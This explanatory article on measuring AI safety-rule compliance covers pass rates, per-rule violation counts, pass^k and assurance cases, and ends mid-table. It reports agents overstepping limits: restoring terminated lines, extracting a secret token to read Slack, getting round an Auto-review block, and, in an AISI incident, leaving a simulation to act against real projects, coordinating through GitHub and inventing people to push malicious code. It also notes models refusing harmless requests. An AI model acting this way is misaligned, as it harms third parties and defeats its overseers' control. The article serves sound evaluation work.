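# Evidence that AI safety rules hold: test logs, violation counts, worked failures and pass rates

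## What does it mean to claim that an AI safety rule holds?

A safety rule states what an AI system must or must not do, precisely enough that someone can tell from the system's actions whether it kept the rule. Developers write such rules for chatbots and for *agents*, systems in which a language model works through a task in many steps and acts on other software, for example by looking up records, taking payments or changing settings. A company that sells such a system will usually claim that it keeps to its rules and support the claim with test results, often a single percentage. How much the percentage shows depends on exactly what the company is claiming.

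### Three rules and what they have in common

The most familiar kind of safety rule is a refusal policy, under which the model must not help with requests for certain kinds of harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a test of such a policy. The company sent the model harmful prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages and measured the share of responses that did not facilitate the harm.

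Other rules limit what an agent may do with its tools, the software functions it can call. A support agent might be allowed to issue refunds only up to a fixed sum and only after checking who the customer is. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide, uses a similar rule as an example. An agent that can delete files may have to get a person's approval before deleting any.

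The third example is a customer-service rule that an agent must not restore a phone line whose contract has ended. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a test in which agents use a company's tools and follow its written policy while dealing with simulated customers. A successor, τ²-bench, includes a telecom company. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, extracted twenty rules from that company's policy and troubleshooting instructions, including the phone-line rule.

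Huang gives all such rules one logical form:

φ = G ∀x (ρ(x) ⇒ χ(x))

The formula means that at every point of the run (G), for every item x, if the condition ρ holds of x, then the obligation χ holds of x. For the phone-line rule, x is a line, ρ(x) is "a record returned to the agent has shown that this line's contract has ended", and χ(x) is "from here on, the agent does not restore this line". A conversation in which no record shows an ended contract satisfies the formula trivially, so it is not evidence that the agent would follow the rule if one did.

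The exact wording of ρ matters too. "Whose contract the record shows as ended" and "whose contract has in fact ended" are different rules, and an agent working from an outdated record can follow the first while breaking the second. A log of what the agent saw and did is enough to check the first rule, but checking the second also requires assurance that the records are current.

Refusal policies are harder to define precisely, since people may disagree about whether an answer "facilitated" anything. Anthropic's guide offers a sensible standard for test tasks, which is that two experts working independently should reach the same verdict. "Be careful with customer data" may be good advice, but it would fail that standard because nobody can count violations of it.

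### What exactly did the company test?

A particular system keeps or breaks a rule, and the language model is only one part of that system. The *configuration* is the model version, prompt, tools, permissions and safeguards that the company tested together. Huang's formal definition is similar but also includes the policy documents and the environment, including users. Changing any of these can change what the system does, so a changed configuration counts as a different system when assessing evidence.

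The Opus 5 figures show the size of the effect. The harmless response rate was 96.34% through the programming interface with no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), and 98.54% on the claude.ai website with a near-final version of the production prompt. Responses failed about two and a half times as often in the first configuration (3.66%) as in the second (1.46%). The website figure covers only the mode in which the model reasons before answering, while the other figure mixes results with and without it, so the prompt was not the only difference. Neither figure includes the real-time probes and offline monitoring that Anthropic applies in production, so customers use a third configuration.

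### One run, step by step

Suppose a mobile operator wants to put an AI agent on its support line. The configuration is a fixed model version, a prompt containing the operator's policy, and tools for looking up a line, taking a payment, restoring a line and transferring the customer to a human. The agent has permission to restore any line without approval. In one test task, set in June, a simulated customer complains that her phone is dead. Her contract has ended, and only human staff can renew it, so the agent should transfer her. The following run is invented.

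| Step | Entry in the test log |
|---|---|
| 0 | Configuration, task and date |
| 1 | Customer reports no service on line 5 |
| 2 | Agent looks up line 5; the record reads "suspended, contract ended 31 March" |
| 3 | Agent finds an overdue bill; customer pays it |
| 4 | Agent calls the restore tool; line 5 is active again |
| 5 | Agent transfers the customer to a colleague; end |
| 6 | Outcome check: transfer took place, pass |
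| 7 | Rule check: ended-contract rule applicable from step 2, violation at step 4 |

Steps 1 to 5 make up a *run*, one complete test of the system from the task to the final output. Step 2 makes the run an *applicable case* of the ended-contract rule, because the situation the rule governs arose. Step 4 is a *violation*. The whole table is a short *test log*, the structured record of inputs, configuration, steps, output and verdict.

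Steps 6 and 7 come from two different tests. Step 6 is an *outcome check*, which looks only at the final result. Yao and colleagues, for example, compare the company's database at the end of the conversation with the state it should be in. The operator's outcome check covers only whether the transfer happened, so a run can pass even if the agent broke a rule along the way. Step 7 comes from a *judge*, the program, model or person that decides whether a run contains a violation. A few lines of code can judge this rule by checking whether two log entries are in the wrong order. For free text, the judge is often another language model, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) says the same of automated evaluations generally.

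The invented run closely resembles a real one. In a τ²-bench recording that Huang examined, the agent looked up a suspended line and received a record with a contract end date of 31 January 2025. It waited while the customer paid an overdue bill, restored the line at step 28 and handed the customer over at step 37. The benchmark required only the handover and gave the run full marks.

Suppose the operator now carries out 500 runs, again with invented numbers. The outcome check passes 475 of them, so the *pass rate*, the share of runs scored as successes, is 95%. The contract has ended in 40 runs, and in 10 of those the agent restores the line anyway. The rule's *violation rate* is the number of violations divided by the number of cases where the rule applies, which is 10/40, or 25%. Someone who divided by all 500 runs instead would get 2%, and could truthfully report from the same logs that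 98% of runs contained no breach of the rule.

The operator could also write up the single run in the table as a *worked example*, giving the rule's wording, the configuration, the task and every step. An outsider could then check the verdict and try to repeat the failure, but couldn't tell from the example how often the failure happens.

### Three strengths of claim

Huang distinguishes three kinds of acceptance condition, and a vendor who says "the rule holds" might mean any of them. They correspond to claims of quite different strength.

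A *test-set claim* is a claim that no violation occurred in a named set of runs. A vendor might write, "In the 500 runs of our June test suite, an ended contract came up 40 times, and the agent never restored the line." The count of 40 is essential. Huang's version requires a minimum number of applicable cases as well as zero violations, because otherwise a vendor could satisfy it with a suite in which the situation never arose. Huang writes that even when the claim is met, it "records a test result, not compliance".

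Anthropic's child-safety results show the limits of claiming that a safety rule holds. Opus 5 gave harmless responses to 100% of a set of single harmful requests. In a separate test through the programming interface, it behaved appropriately throughout 86% of longer conversations on the same subject. The second test used a different scoring rubric, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but the first result alone would not have shown that the model sometimes behaved inappropriately in longer conversations.

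A *rate claim* is a claim, at a stated confidence, that violations are rarer than a stated rate in a named population of uses. An example is "With 95% confidence, the agent wrongly restores the line in fewer than 1 in 100 of our customers' calls about ended contracts." In symbols, Pr(violation) ≤ ε with confidence 1 − δ, where ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05 in this example. The claim is about calls that nobody has tested, most of which have not happened yet. Recorded runs therefore cannot support it without a named population and some reason to think that the tests resemble that population.

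NIST's *New Report* of February 2026, official guidance on AI measurement from the US standards institute, makes nearly the same distinction. A single accuracy figure can describe either how well a model does on a fixed set of test questions or how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. The two need different calculations. The second carries more uncertainty because the test questions are only a sample of that population, and two models may differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly on the population. Even the larger population of questions may be very different from real use. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports on an Anthropic paper of November 2026, which argues that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations.

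An *exact claim* is a claim that a violation cannot occur in a given configuration, under stated assumptions. The vendor might say, "In the product we ship, the agent cannot restore a line after a record has shown its contract as ended, provided that every restore call passes through our gate and the gate keeps that record." A gate is software that sits between the agent and its tools and refuses forbidden calls. Huang replayed 30 recorded violations of the ended-contract rule against such a gate, and it rejected all 30. However, the guarantee depends on how the gate works, so it would be the same if there had been three recordings or none.

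For a narrow class of rules, exact claims nearly settle whether the rule holds. The guarantee applies only to the gated system, which is a different configuration from the ungated one. Gates can only block actions, so they can't enforce rules that require one, such as "run a diagnostic after every repair". Huang's gates reject only tool calls, so they don't restrict what an agent writes to a customer. Enforcing a refusal policy would require a filter that judges whether text is harmful, and such a filter can be wrong, as any judge can.

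### "Our model complies 99% of the time"

Suppose a vendor supports this sentence with 1,000 test runs, 990 of which passed. Which of the three claims is the vendor making?

The vendor's 99% figure could describe only the test set. In that case, every safety rule may have held in all 1,000 runs if the agent merely failed to finish the task in the ten that didn't pass, but not if any of those ten contains a violation. The figure could also be a forecast that fewer than one in a hundred of the buyer's own conversations will go wrong, in which case the vendor still needs to specify a population and a confidence level. Or it could accompany an exact claim that the forbidden action cannot happen because the product has a gate that blocks it. The missing 1% would then be runs in which the gate stopped the agent and left the customer without an answer.

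The phrase "of the time" is also unclear. Suppose an ended contract came up in only ten of the 1,000 runs, and the agent restored the line in all ten. Then 99% of the runs contain no violation, even though the agent broke the rule every time it applied.

One remedy is to make vendors fill in a form. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, a paper for AAAI 2026, Zhao proposes a machine-readable record for each safety claim with six fields: the property, a plain description, the metric, the value, the evidence and the context. The evidence field holds a cryptographic fingerprint of the exact artifact tested and a link to the log. The vendor's 99% would supply the value and little else. The format has no separate field for the population of uses or the confidence level, so a vendor claiming a rate would have to state them under the metric or the context.

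### From claim to assurance case

A well-specified claim still needs support. An *assurance case* is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence and assumptions that support it. When the claim is that the system is safe, engineers call this a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and stresses that such a case concerns a given application in a given operating environment. A common layout, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes for AI, consists of claims, arguments and evidence. For the mobile operator, the claim might be that the shipped agent does not restore lines whose contracts have ended. The evidence would be the gate's code, the test logs and a check of how quickly the contract database updates. The argument would be that every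 restore call goes through the gate, that the gate refuses whenever the record shows an ended contract, and that the record is current. This layout helps a sceptical reader see that the database is the weak point, because the gate could allow a wrong restore if the record were out of date. Real cases combine many more pieces of evidence.

### Who has to decide, and what

A security officer must decide whether to deploy the system, and with which safeguards. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), a British government post, distinguishes testing, which produces evidence, from evaluation, which interprets that evidence in context, and assurance, which provides confidence that a system, or a change to it, is ready to deploy. The officer needs evidence about the configuration that the organisation will run, with its own prompts, data and permissions. Biometric Update's *BSI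 launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes a British Standards Institution scheme, announced in October 2026, that tests the finished application rather than only the underlying model. A violation rate of 25% need not rule out deployment, since the operator could withdraw the agent's permission to restore lines, require a colleague's approval or install a gate. The operator would then need to test the new configuration.

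A regulator must decide whether the company met a duty, which may concern the company's controls and records as much as the system's behaviour. California's new law on auditors defines a covered AI audit as one that assesses the controls necessary for compliance with state law, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. In the European Union, the AI Office has had powers since 2 August 2026 to demand documentation from providers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. But Martino Lena (2026) objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that providers still partly define what counts as safe and are not obliged to disclose choices, such as when to stop testing, as decisions. A regulator in that position can establish that a company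 followed its own rule without being able to judge whether the rule was good.

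## What does a headline pass rate measure?

The mobile operator's 95% is 475 passes divided by 500 runs. Someone first had to decide how long a run lasts, what it takes to pass, how to treat repeated attempts at the same task, and which runs to count. Different decisions can produce very different percentages from the same behaviour.

### What counts as one run

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the company's flagship model of September 2026, reports results from long simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. Anthropic's child-safety figure of 86% for Opus 5 was instead a share of whole conversations. Suppose a model writes twenty messages per conversation and breaks policy in 2% of its messages. Its score by message is 98%, but if the breaches are independent,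 only about 67% of its conversations contain no breach.

Testing some rules requires more than one response per case. To test whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 treats political views fairly, Anthropic uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, where each pair contains the same request made from opposite political sides. One answer alone can't show whether the model was even-handed, so each pair has to count as one case.

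A pass rate also depends on the length of the run. OpenAI gave *dots*, its always-on agents built on Astra, chains of related tasks in which the limits of their authority often changed without the user saying so. The agents moderately overstepped those limits in 8.6% of chains with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of chains with ten. If every task carried the same independent risk, increasing the total from seven tasks to twelve would raise the rate from 8.6% to only about 14%. Chance may explain part of the gap, but a buyer whose agents work all day should not rely on a pass rate from short tasks.

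### What counts as a pass

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with Astra in place of the original model, and used a monitor to grade each result for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor flagged 34 tasks (0.063%) at severity 3 or above. It flagged another 13.62% at severity 1 or 2, typically for overstated confidence or exaggerated claims of success. The pass rate is therefore 99.94% if only severe flags count as failures, and about 86% if all flags do. OpenAI reports both sets of flags, but a vendor that wanted a single headline figure could choose either rate.

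A model that refuses every request would pass every refusal test. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the high scores on jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in the family, may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests too. Reports can show whether this is happening by also giving the share of harmless requests that the model does not refuse. GPT-6 Sol gave safe responses to 99.8% of severe biology prompts, up from 94.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless biology prompts that the model did not wrongly refuse fell from 98.9% to 96.4%.

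Reviewers may also change a judge's verdict. In two of the tests on simulated long-running work, the judge flagged one of Astra's runs and a manual review found a false alarm. Checking flagged runs by hand is good practice, but if reviewers reread only those, their corrections can only raise the pass rate, because nobody checks the runs that the judge passed for violations.

### How to combine repeated attempts

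A language model's output is partly random, so an agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Let p be the probability of a pass, and suppose that the runs are independent. Then over k attempts:

- the probability of at least one pass is 1 − (1 − p)^k
- the probability that all k attempts pass is p^k

With p = 50% and ten attempts, the first formula gives 99.9% and the second 0.1%. The first is a reasonable measure when someone can inspect the attempts and keep a good one, as with a computer program that either works or doesn't. Safety rules rarely allow this, because a wrong payment has already gone out by the time anyone looks. For them the second formula is the relevant one, and it falls quickly:

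| Compliance per run | All of 10 runs comply | All of 100 | All of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 13% | practically 0% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A system that complies 98% of the time will probably break its rules at least once in a hundred runs. It would need to comply about 99.95% of the time to have a 95% chance of completing a hundred runs without a violation.

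Yao and colleagues introduced the all-k measure for agents, called pass^k, in 2024 as part of τ-bench. GPT-4o, then one of the best models available, completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends τ-bench for studying consistency partly because errors can accumulate over its long dialogues. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents to call tools, reports pass^k on the benchmark's 115 retail tasks and on a newer variant with more varied simulated customers.

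Testers can't observe p directly, so they estimate pass^k from c successes in n trials of a task. The standard estimate is the share of possible groups of k trials that contain only successes, which is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If an agent passes three of four trials, three of the six possible pairs of trials contain two passes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 50%. Squaring the observed 75% pass rate would give 56%, but this method overstates consistency on average.

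Independence is a strong assumption, and two quite different agents can have the same headline pass rate. Suppose one agent has a 98% chance of complying on each task, while another always complies on 98 tasks out of a hundred and never on the other two. Both score 98% on single runs. If testers repeat each task a hundred times, the first agent has no breaches on about 13% of the tasks, and the second has none on 98% of them. If a company's next hundred calls are a random mixture of those tasks, it has a 13% chance of seeing no breaches with either agent. But the second agent's failures are much easier to deal with, because the company can find the two bad tasks and send them to a human.

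OpenAI applies the all-k rule to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, in conversations where the attacker can adapt. If the attacker gets k attempts, the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. The attacker needs to succeed only once, so the corresponding attack success rate is 1 − p^k, where p is the model's pass rate on a single attempt.

### Which tests the rate leaves out

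Developers regularly replace their tests, often for good reasons. OpenAI retired two tests of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions try to redirect an agent, because recent models pass almost all of them. For its main safety categories, the company now reports results on a harder set of conversations, built around cases that existing models handled badly. It warns that error rates on this set do not represent average traffic. A model that scores 90% on the harder set may therefore be safer than one that scored 99% on the old set.

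Test categories also change between model cards. *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists three changes from earlier cards: a new category for illegal and controlled substances, separate tests for self-harm and disordered eating, and a merger of two child-safety tests. The model's overall harmless response rate was 97.84%, about 1.4 percentage points below that of Claude Opus 4.6. When two cards use different categories, some of the difference between their overall rates may come from the change in categories.

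The mix of tests can greatly affect the overall rate, even within one card. OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplaces, under a policy that tells the agent when to ask for approval, and found misaligned outcomes in 3.0% of cases overall. The rate was 4.5% for leaking data, 4.3% for unauthorised transactions and 0.0% for destructive actions. The overall rate is lower than two of these, so it must be an average over tests for different kinds of harm. Adding more tests of destructive actions would lower it without any change to the model.

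Testers sometimes discard runs after a test. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, dropped all results from one *scaffold*, the software that turns a model into an agent, after an automated reading of the logs showed that test data had leaked into it. Keeping those results would have been worse, but a vendor could just as easily exclude runs that make its product look bad. A reader of any pass rate should therefore ask how many runs the testers excluded and why.

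### Why an outcome check cannot bound violations

Even if the vendor has disclosed all of this and the pass rate is accurate, a pass rate from an outcome check sets no limit on how often the agent breaks a rule. Huang proves this in a few lines.

Let V be the runs that contain a violation, F the runs that the outcome check fails, and B the runs that contain a violation and pass the check anyway. Every run in V either fails the check, which puts it in F, or passes, which puts it in B. Therefore

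P(V) = P(V and F) + P(B) ≤ P(F) + P(B)

A pass rate of 95% means P(F) is 5%, but it gives no information about P(B). In the extreme case, the agent breaks the rule in every run and the check never detects it, so P(F) is 0 and P(V) is 1.

Take 1,000 runs of which 950 pass:

- If none of the 950 contains a violation, at most 50 runs do, or 5%.
- If 190 of the 950 contain one, between 190 and 240 runs do, or 19% to 24%.

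The headline is 95% both times. (These are shares of all runs, not of applicable cases.)

The gap closes if the check fails every run that contains a violation, because B is then empty. Single-response refusal tests come close to this. The response is all that the model did, so B contains only the judge's mistakes. But an agent does many things before the final result. Yao and colleagues' comparison of databases will catch a wrong refund that is still in the database at the end, but not a customer's address read out to a stranger. The check on the telecom tasks that Huang studied can require an action but cannot forbid one, and it passed 22 of the 30 runs in which the agent restored a line even though the contract had ended.

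An agent can also fail an outcome check without breaking any rule. In one of Huang's recordings, the agent worked for 49 steps and violated none of the audited rules, but never fixed the fault. The pass rate on an outcome check, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent followed the rules.

The vendor needs an estimate of P(B), and repeating the outcome check won't provide one. Someone has to check passing runs, preferably a random sample, against the rule itself. If tests show that P(F) is below 2% and P(B) is below 3%, each with 97.5% confidence, then P(V) is below 5% with at least 95% confidence. The two tests need not be independent, because the chance that at least one bound is wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances of error.

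### How recent system cards report compliance

OpenAI and Anthropic use similar main measures. OpenAI's *safe completion rate* is the share of cases in which neither the model's response nor its actions violate OpenAI's policies, and Anthropic's card for Opus 5 uses the harmless response rate. Both companies run these tests without the additional safeguards they use in their products.

OpenAI gives the most statistical detail for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. The table shows the share of attacks that each model refused, with 95% confidence intervals:

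| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% (3.6–8.1) | 97.3% (95.6–98.7) |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% (7.4–13.5) | 98.2% (96.8–99.5) |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% (17.6–25.7) | 94.7% (92.5–96.8) |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% (43.2–53.3) | 98.3% (96.9–99.5) |
| Cyber | 59.0% (53.9–64.1) | 91.5% (88.4–94.4) |

This is much better than a single number because the breakdown shows that cyber attacks were Astra's weakest category, and the intervals show how much each result could vary from sampling alone. OpenAI does not give the number of prompts, but the width of the intervals suggests a few hundred in each category.

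The improvement is large partly because OpenAI had other models generate the prompts specifically to break its earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. OpenAI also took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to produce training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise the attacks. OpenAI's account of the launch, *path to astra*, gives the cyber result in one sentence, as refusal rates of 91.5% for Astra and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who read only that sentence would not know that the prompts were built to defeat models like GPT-5.6 Sol.

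Elsewhere the card gives counts. OpenAI tested whether dots adapt when someone withdraws a permission or changes a task's scope partway through, and reports an "alignment pass rate" of 91.8%, or 45 of 49 episodes. With so few episodes, a 95% interval would run from about 81% to 97%. The agents passed all 17 cases in which a permission changed explicitly and 28 of the other 32, or 87.5%. According to OpenAI, the four failures involved some ambiguity about what the agent was allowed to do. A security officer can learn far more from the count and partial breakdown than from the percentage, because they show that the failures involved unstated limits.

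Neither company bases its overall judgement on such rates alone. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

All these figures also go out of date quickly. OpenAI added GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card on 22 September, and its *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum, dated 29 October, for an updated Luna. Buyers who rely on a card should check that it describes the version they are buying.

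### What pass rates do well

Pass rates still deserve their place at the front of a safety report, partly because they are cheap to produce. Kapoor and colleagues carried out 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than two dollars per run. Their shared testing software cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours. At that price, a developer can test every new version, which would be impossible if experts had to read every log.

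Because the procedure is fixed, other people can repeat it, and the developer can change one thing at a time and measure the effect. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. These counts measure the effect of the wording more clearly than a collection of striking transcripts could.

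The test conditions have to stay fixed, which is harder than it sounds. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier work had tested at least four of their nine models with the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks. They also found that some providers replace the model behind an unchanged name without notice. Small changes to a test also matter. OpenAI tests whether an agent respects a refusal by *Auto-review*, a second model that can block the agent's commands. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, and in 7.3% after OpenAI slightly updated the test.

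When test conditions stay the same, a drop in the pass rate is a good warning that a model has gotten worse. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on its new models to check that old weaknesses have not returned. In its cybersecurity tests on production-style chats, the average safety score fell from 0.983 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.957 for GPT-6 Sol, which the company reports as a modest regression. The newer model had improved on most other safety measures, so anyone judging from general impressions could easily have missed the decline. Even an unrepresentative test is useful for this purpose, because its score only has to fall when the model gets worse.

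Finally, a pass rate over a fixed set of tests is harder to cherry-pick than anecdotes. OpenAI describes four of Astra's severe flags from the simulated coding tasks. In one, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. Four examples could make Astra look dangerous or safe, depending on who picks them. Across the same 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 severe flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. If the monitor is about equally accurate for both models, Astra seriously oversteps about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in this kind of work.

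## What do violation counts for each rule add?

Counting violations for each rule shows which rules the agent breaks, and how often it breaks them when they apply. This takes more work than an outcome check, because someone has to write the rules precisely and the judge needs the whole log.

### 456 telecom runs, checked rule by rule

Huang did this for 456 recorded conversations released with τ²-bench, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each of 114 tasks four times and GPT-4.1 played the customers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025 and newer models have long since overtaken it, so the exact figures are weak evidence about today's agents. They do allow a direct comparison between two ways of scoring the same runs.

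A human audit led to repairs in two of the twenty rules. A program then applied every rule to every run. A second program, written separately from the same rule texts, reached the same verdict in all 9,120 combinations. This agreement makes a programming error unlikely, but both programs rely on the same interpretation of the policy.

Passing the benchmark's outcome check was almost no evidence that the agent had followed the policy. Excluding one rule about message format, the agent broke at least one rule in 160 of the 225 runs that passed (71%) and in 178 of the 231 that failed (77%).

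The counts differ enormously from rule to rule. These are nine of the twenty:

| Rule | Applicable cases | Violations | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer before changing the account | 302 | 0 | 0% |
| Check data usage before selling extra data | 181 | 0 | 0% |
| Look up the plan's price before selling extra data | 181 | 4 | 2% |
| Run a diagnostic after fixing the device | 435 | 23 | 5% |
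| Check the network before working on the SIM card | 47 | 18 | 38% |
| Confirm that the SIM card works after reseating it | 218 | 118 | 54% |
| Check the network mode when the fault calls for it | 224 | 132 | 59% |
| Do not restore a line after a record shows an ended contract | 32 | 30 | 94% |
| Do not write text and call a tool in the same message | 456 | 452 | 99% |

An operator can use this table to decide what the agent should be allowed to do, which an overall percentage would not make possible. The agent always identified customers before changing their accounts, so letting it change accounts looks fairly safe for calls like these. It almost never followed the rule on ended contracts, so it should not be able to restore lines without a further check.

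### Choosing the denominator

The agent broke the ended-contract rule in 30 of the 32 runs where it applied, which is a violation rate of 94%. Dividing by all 456 runs instead gives 6.6%, which sounds like an occasional lapse. A simple product connects the two figures:

violations / all runs = (applicable cases / all runs) × (violations / applicable cases)

6.6% ≈ 7.0% × 94%

The 7.0% depends on the mix of conversations in the test suite, so only the 94% describes the agent. If the benchmark had included another 456 conversations with customers whose contracts were all current, the share of runs with a violation would have fallen to 3.3% without any change in the agent. If an operator used the same agent in a campaign to win back former customers, and half of all calls involved ended contracts, the agent would wrongly restore the line in about 47% of calls.

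The figure for all runs can still help an operator estimate how many lines will be wrongly restored next month. But the operator should calculate the figure using its own share of ended contracts, not the benchmark's.

A second released set of recordings, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and a different version of the policy, contains 22 more breaches of the ended-contract rule, so the problem is not limited to one model.

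Even the right denominator can contain less information than its size suggests. The agent attempted each task four times, so the 32 applicable cases could come from as few as eight tasks. Four breaches on one task show that the agent consistently gets that situation wrong, but they are weaker evidence about other situations than one breach on each of four tasks would be.

The same caution applies to rules with no violations. Seven of the twenty rules had none, and each of those applied in at least 83 runs, so the absence of violations is some evidence that these rules hold. It would be very weak evidence for a rule that rarely applied, because an agent that breaks a rule half the time still has a one-in-eight chance of no violations in three applicable cases. Huang required only one applicable case per rule for this suite, which is a very low minimum.

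### Why a total can mislead

Adding up the violations is a bad way to summarise such a table, because the total gives every violation the same weight. Counted at most once per rule per run, the agent's violations total 992. Of these, 452 were violations of the rule against mixing text and tool calls, and 540 were violations of the other nineteen rules. A developer could nearly halve the total by correcting that formatting habit, while stopping the agent from restoring lines with ended contracts, which matters far more to the company, would reduce it by only 3%.

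Counting runs with at least one violation doesn't help either, because 452 of the 456 runs violated the formatting rule. Huang sensibly reports the other nineteen rules separately.

A more general remedy is to sort violations into severity classes. OpenAI's monitor did this afterwards, by grading each coding task from 0 to 4. Testers can also assign each rule a class in advance, as *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) did in a test where language models traded shares and cryptocurrencies. Five models traded play money at live prices for about 30 days in April and May 2026, making new decisions every four hours. Hard rules set limits, such as a maximum leverage of five times and no more than 15% of the portfolio in any single asset. Soft rules expressed preferences, such as how much cash to hold. When the two conflicted, the models had to put the hard rules first.

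A program checked every decision. GPT-5.4 missed the preferred range for cash 81 times per 100 decisions and broke the 15% limit 31 times. If the violations were simply added together, misses of the preferred range would have counted more than twice as much as breaches of the limit. Zhao and colleagues combine hard and soft rules into one score, but credit for soft rules depends on compliance with the hard ones, so a model cannot make up for a dangerous position by holding the right amount of cash.

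The breakdown by rule was even more useful than the breakdown by class. Zhao and colleagues found that most hard-rule failures came from the 15% limit, which Qwen3-Max broke 36 times per 100 decisions. The overall failure rate on hard rules was 38.7% for Qwen3-Max and 31.8% for GPT-5.4.

Judging by the logs, the models generally seem to have miscalculated how existing holdings, new orders and price changes would combine, rather than ignored the limit. They also sometimes bought right up to 15% without leaving a margin. A developer who knows this can have ordinary software calculate the position each order would produce and reject orders that are too large, which would probably help more than telling the model to follow its rules more carefully.

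The trading results didn't show this problem. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 earned almost the same return, 5.74% and 5.77%, but their pass rates on hard rules were 68% and 88%.

### Counting actions, runs or incidents

A count also depends on what the tester treats as one violation. *Incident Report*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in August 2026, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, set in simulated networks and given to seven models. On 28 July, a security alert led staff to discover that an agent had gone beyond the simulation and was acting against a real software project. AISI then reviewed all the runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, spread over 10 runs, so the count is 19 by action but 10 by run.

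| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The overall figure of 8% is not representative of any of these models. Someone deciding whether to use Mythos 5 needs the 21%, but even that is hard to interpret. AISI stresses that the 19 cases were a few connected behaviours rather than separate incidents, and most came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

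The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. The messages included instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. A standard margin of error for 10 out of 122 would be wrong here because it assumes that one run has no effect on the next.

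An organisation should count the runs that broke a rule to learn how often runs go wrong, and count the individual violations if it has to clean up afterwards. Reporting both takes almost no extra work, as long as the report also shows which violations came from the same run.

A violation count also leaves out severity. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. A count of 19 gives this attempt the same weight as any lesser action on the list. AISI assessed each event for its potential to cause harm, which is a better guide to what might happen next time than the actual damage. A scale based on actual damage would rate the whole episode as minor, because AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, even though the worst attempt failed only because a human maintainer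 spotted the code and refused it.

These rates come from tests in which AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse, so they do not describe any product on sale. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable unless it went beyond its task. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

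### Comparing models with people

A violation rate is easier to judge beside the rate for people doing the same work. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) attempted this comparison for security operations centres, the teams that respond to attacks on an organisation's computers. Two models drafted a response plan for each of 200 closed incidents from a centre in the financial sector, using a catalogue of five actions. Each model worked once with the policy rules in its prompt and once without, producing 800 plans in total. A program checked these plans and the actions that human analysts had recorded for the same incidents.

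| Author of the plan | Plans with a violation, no rules in prompt | Plans with a violation, rules in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

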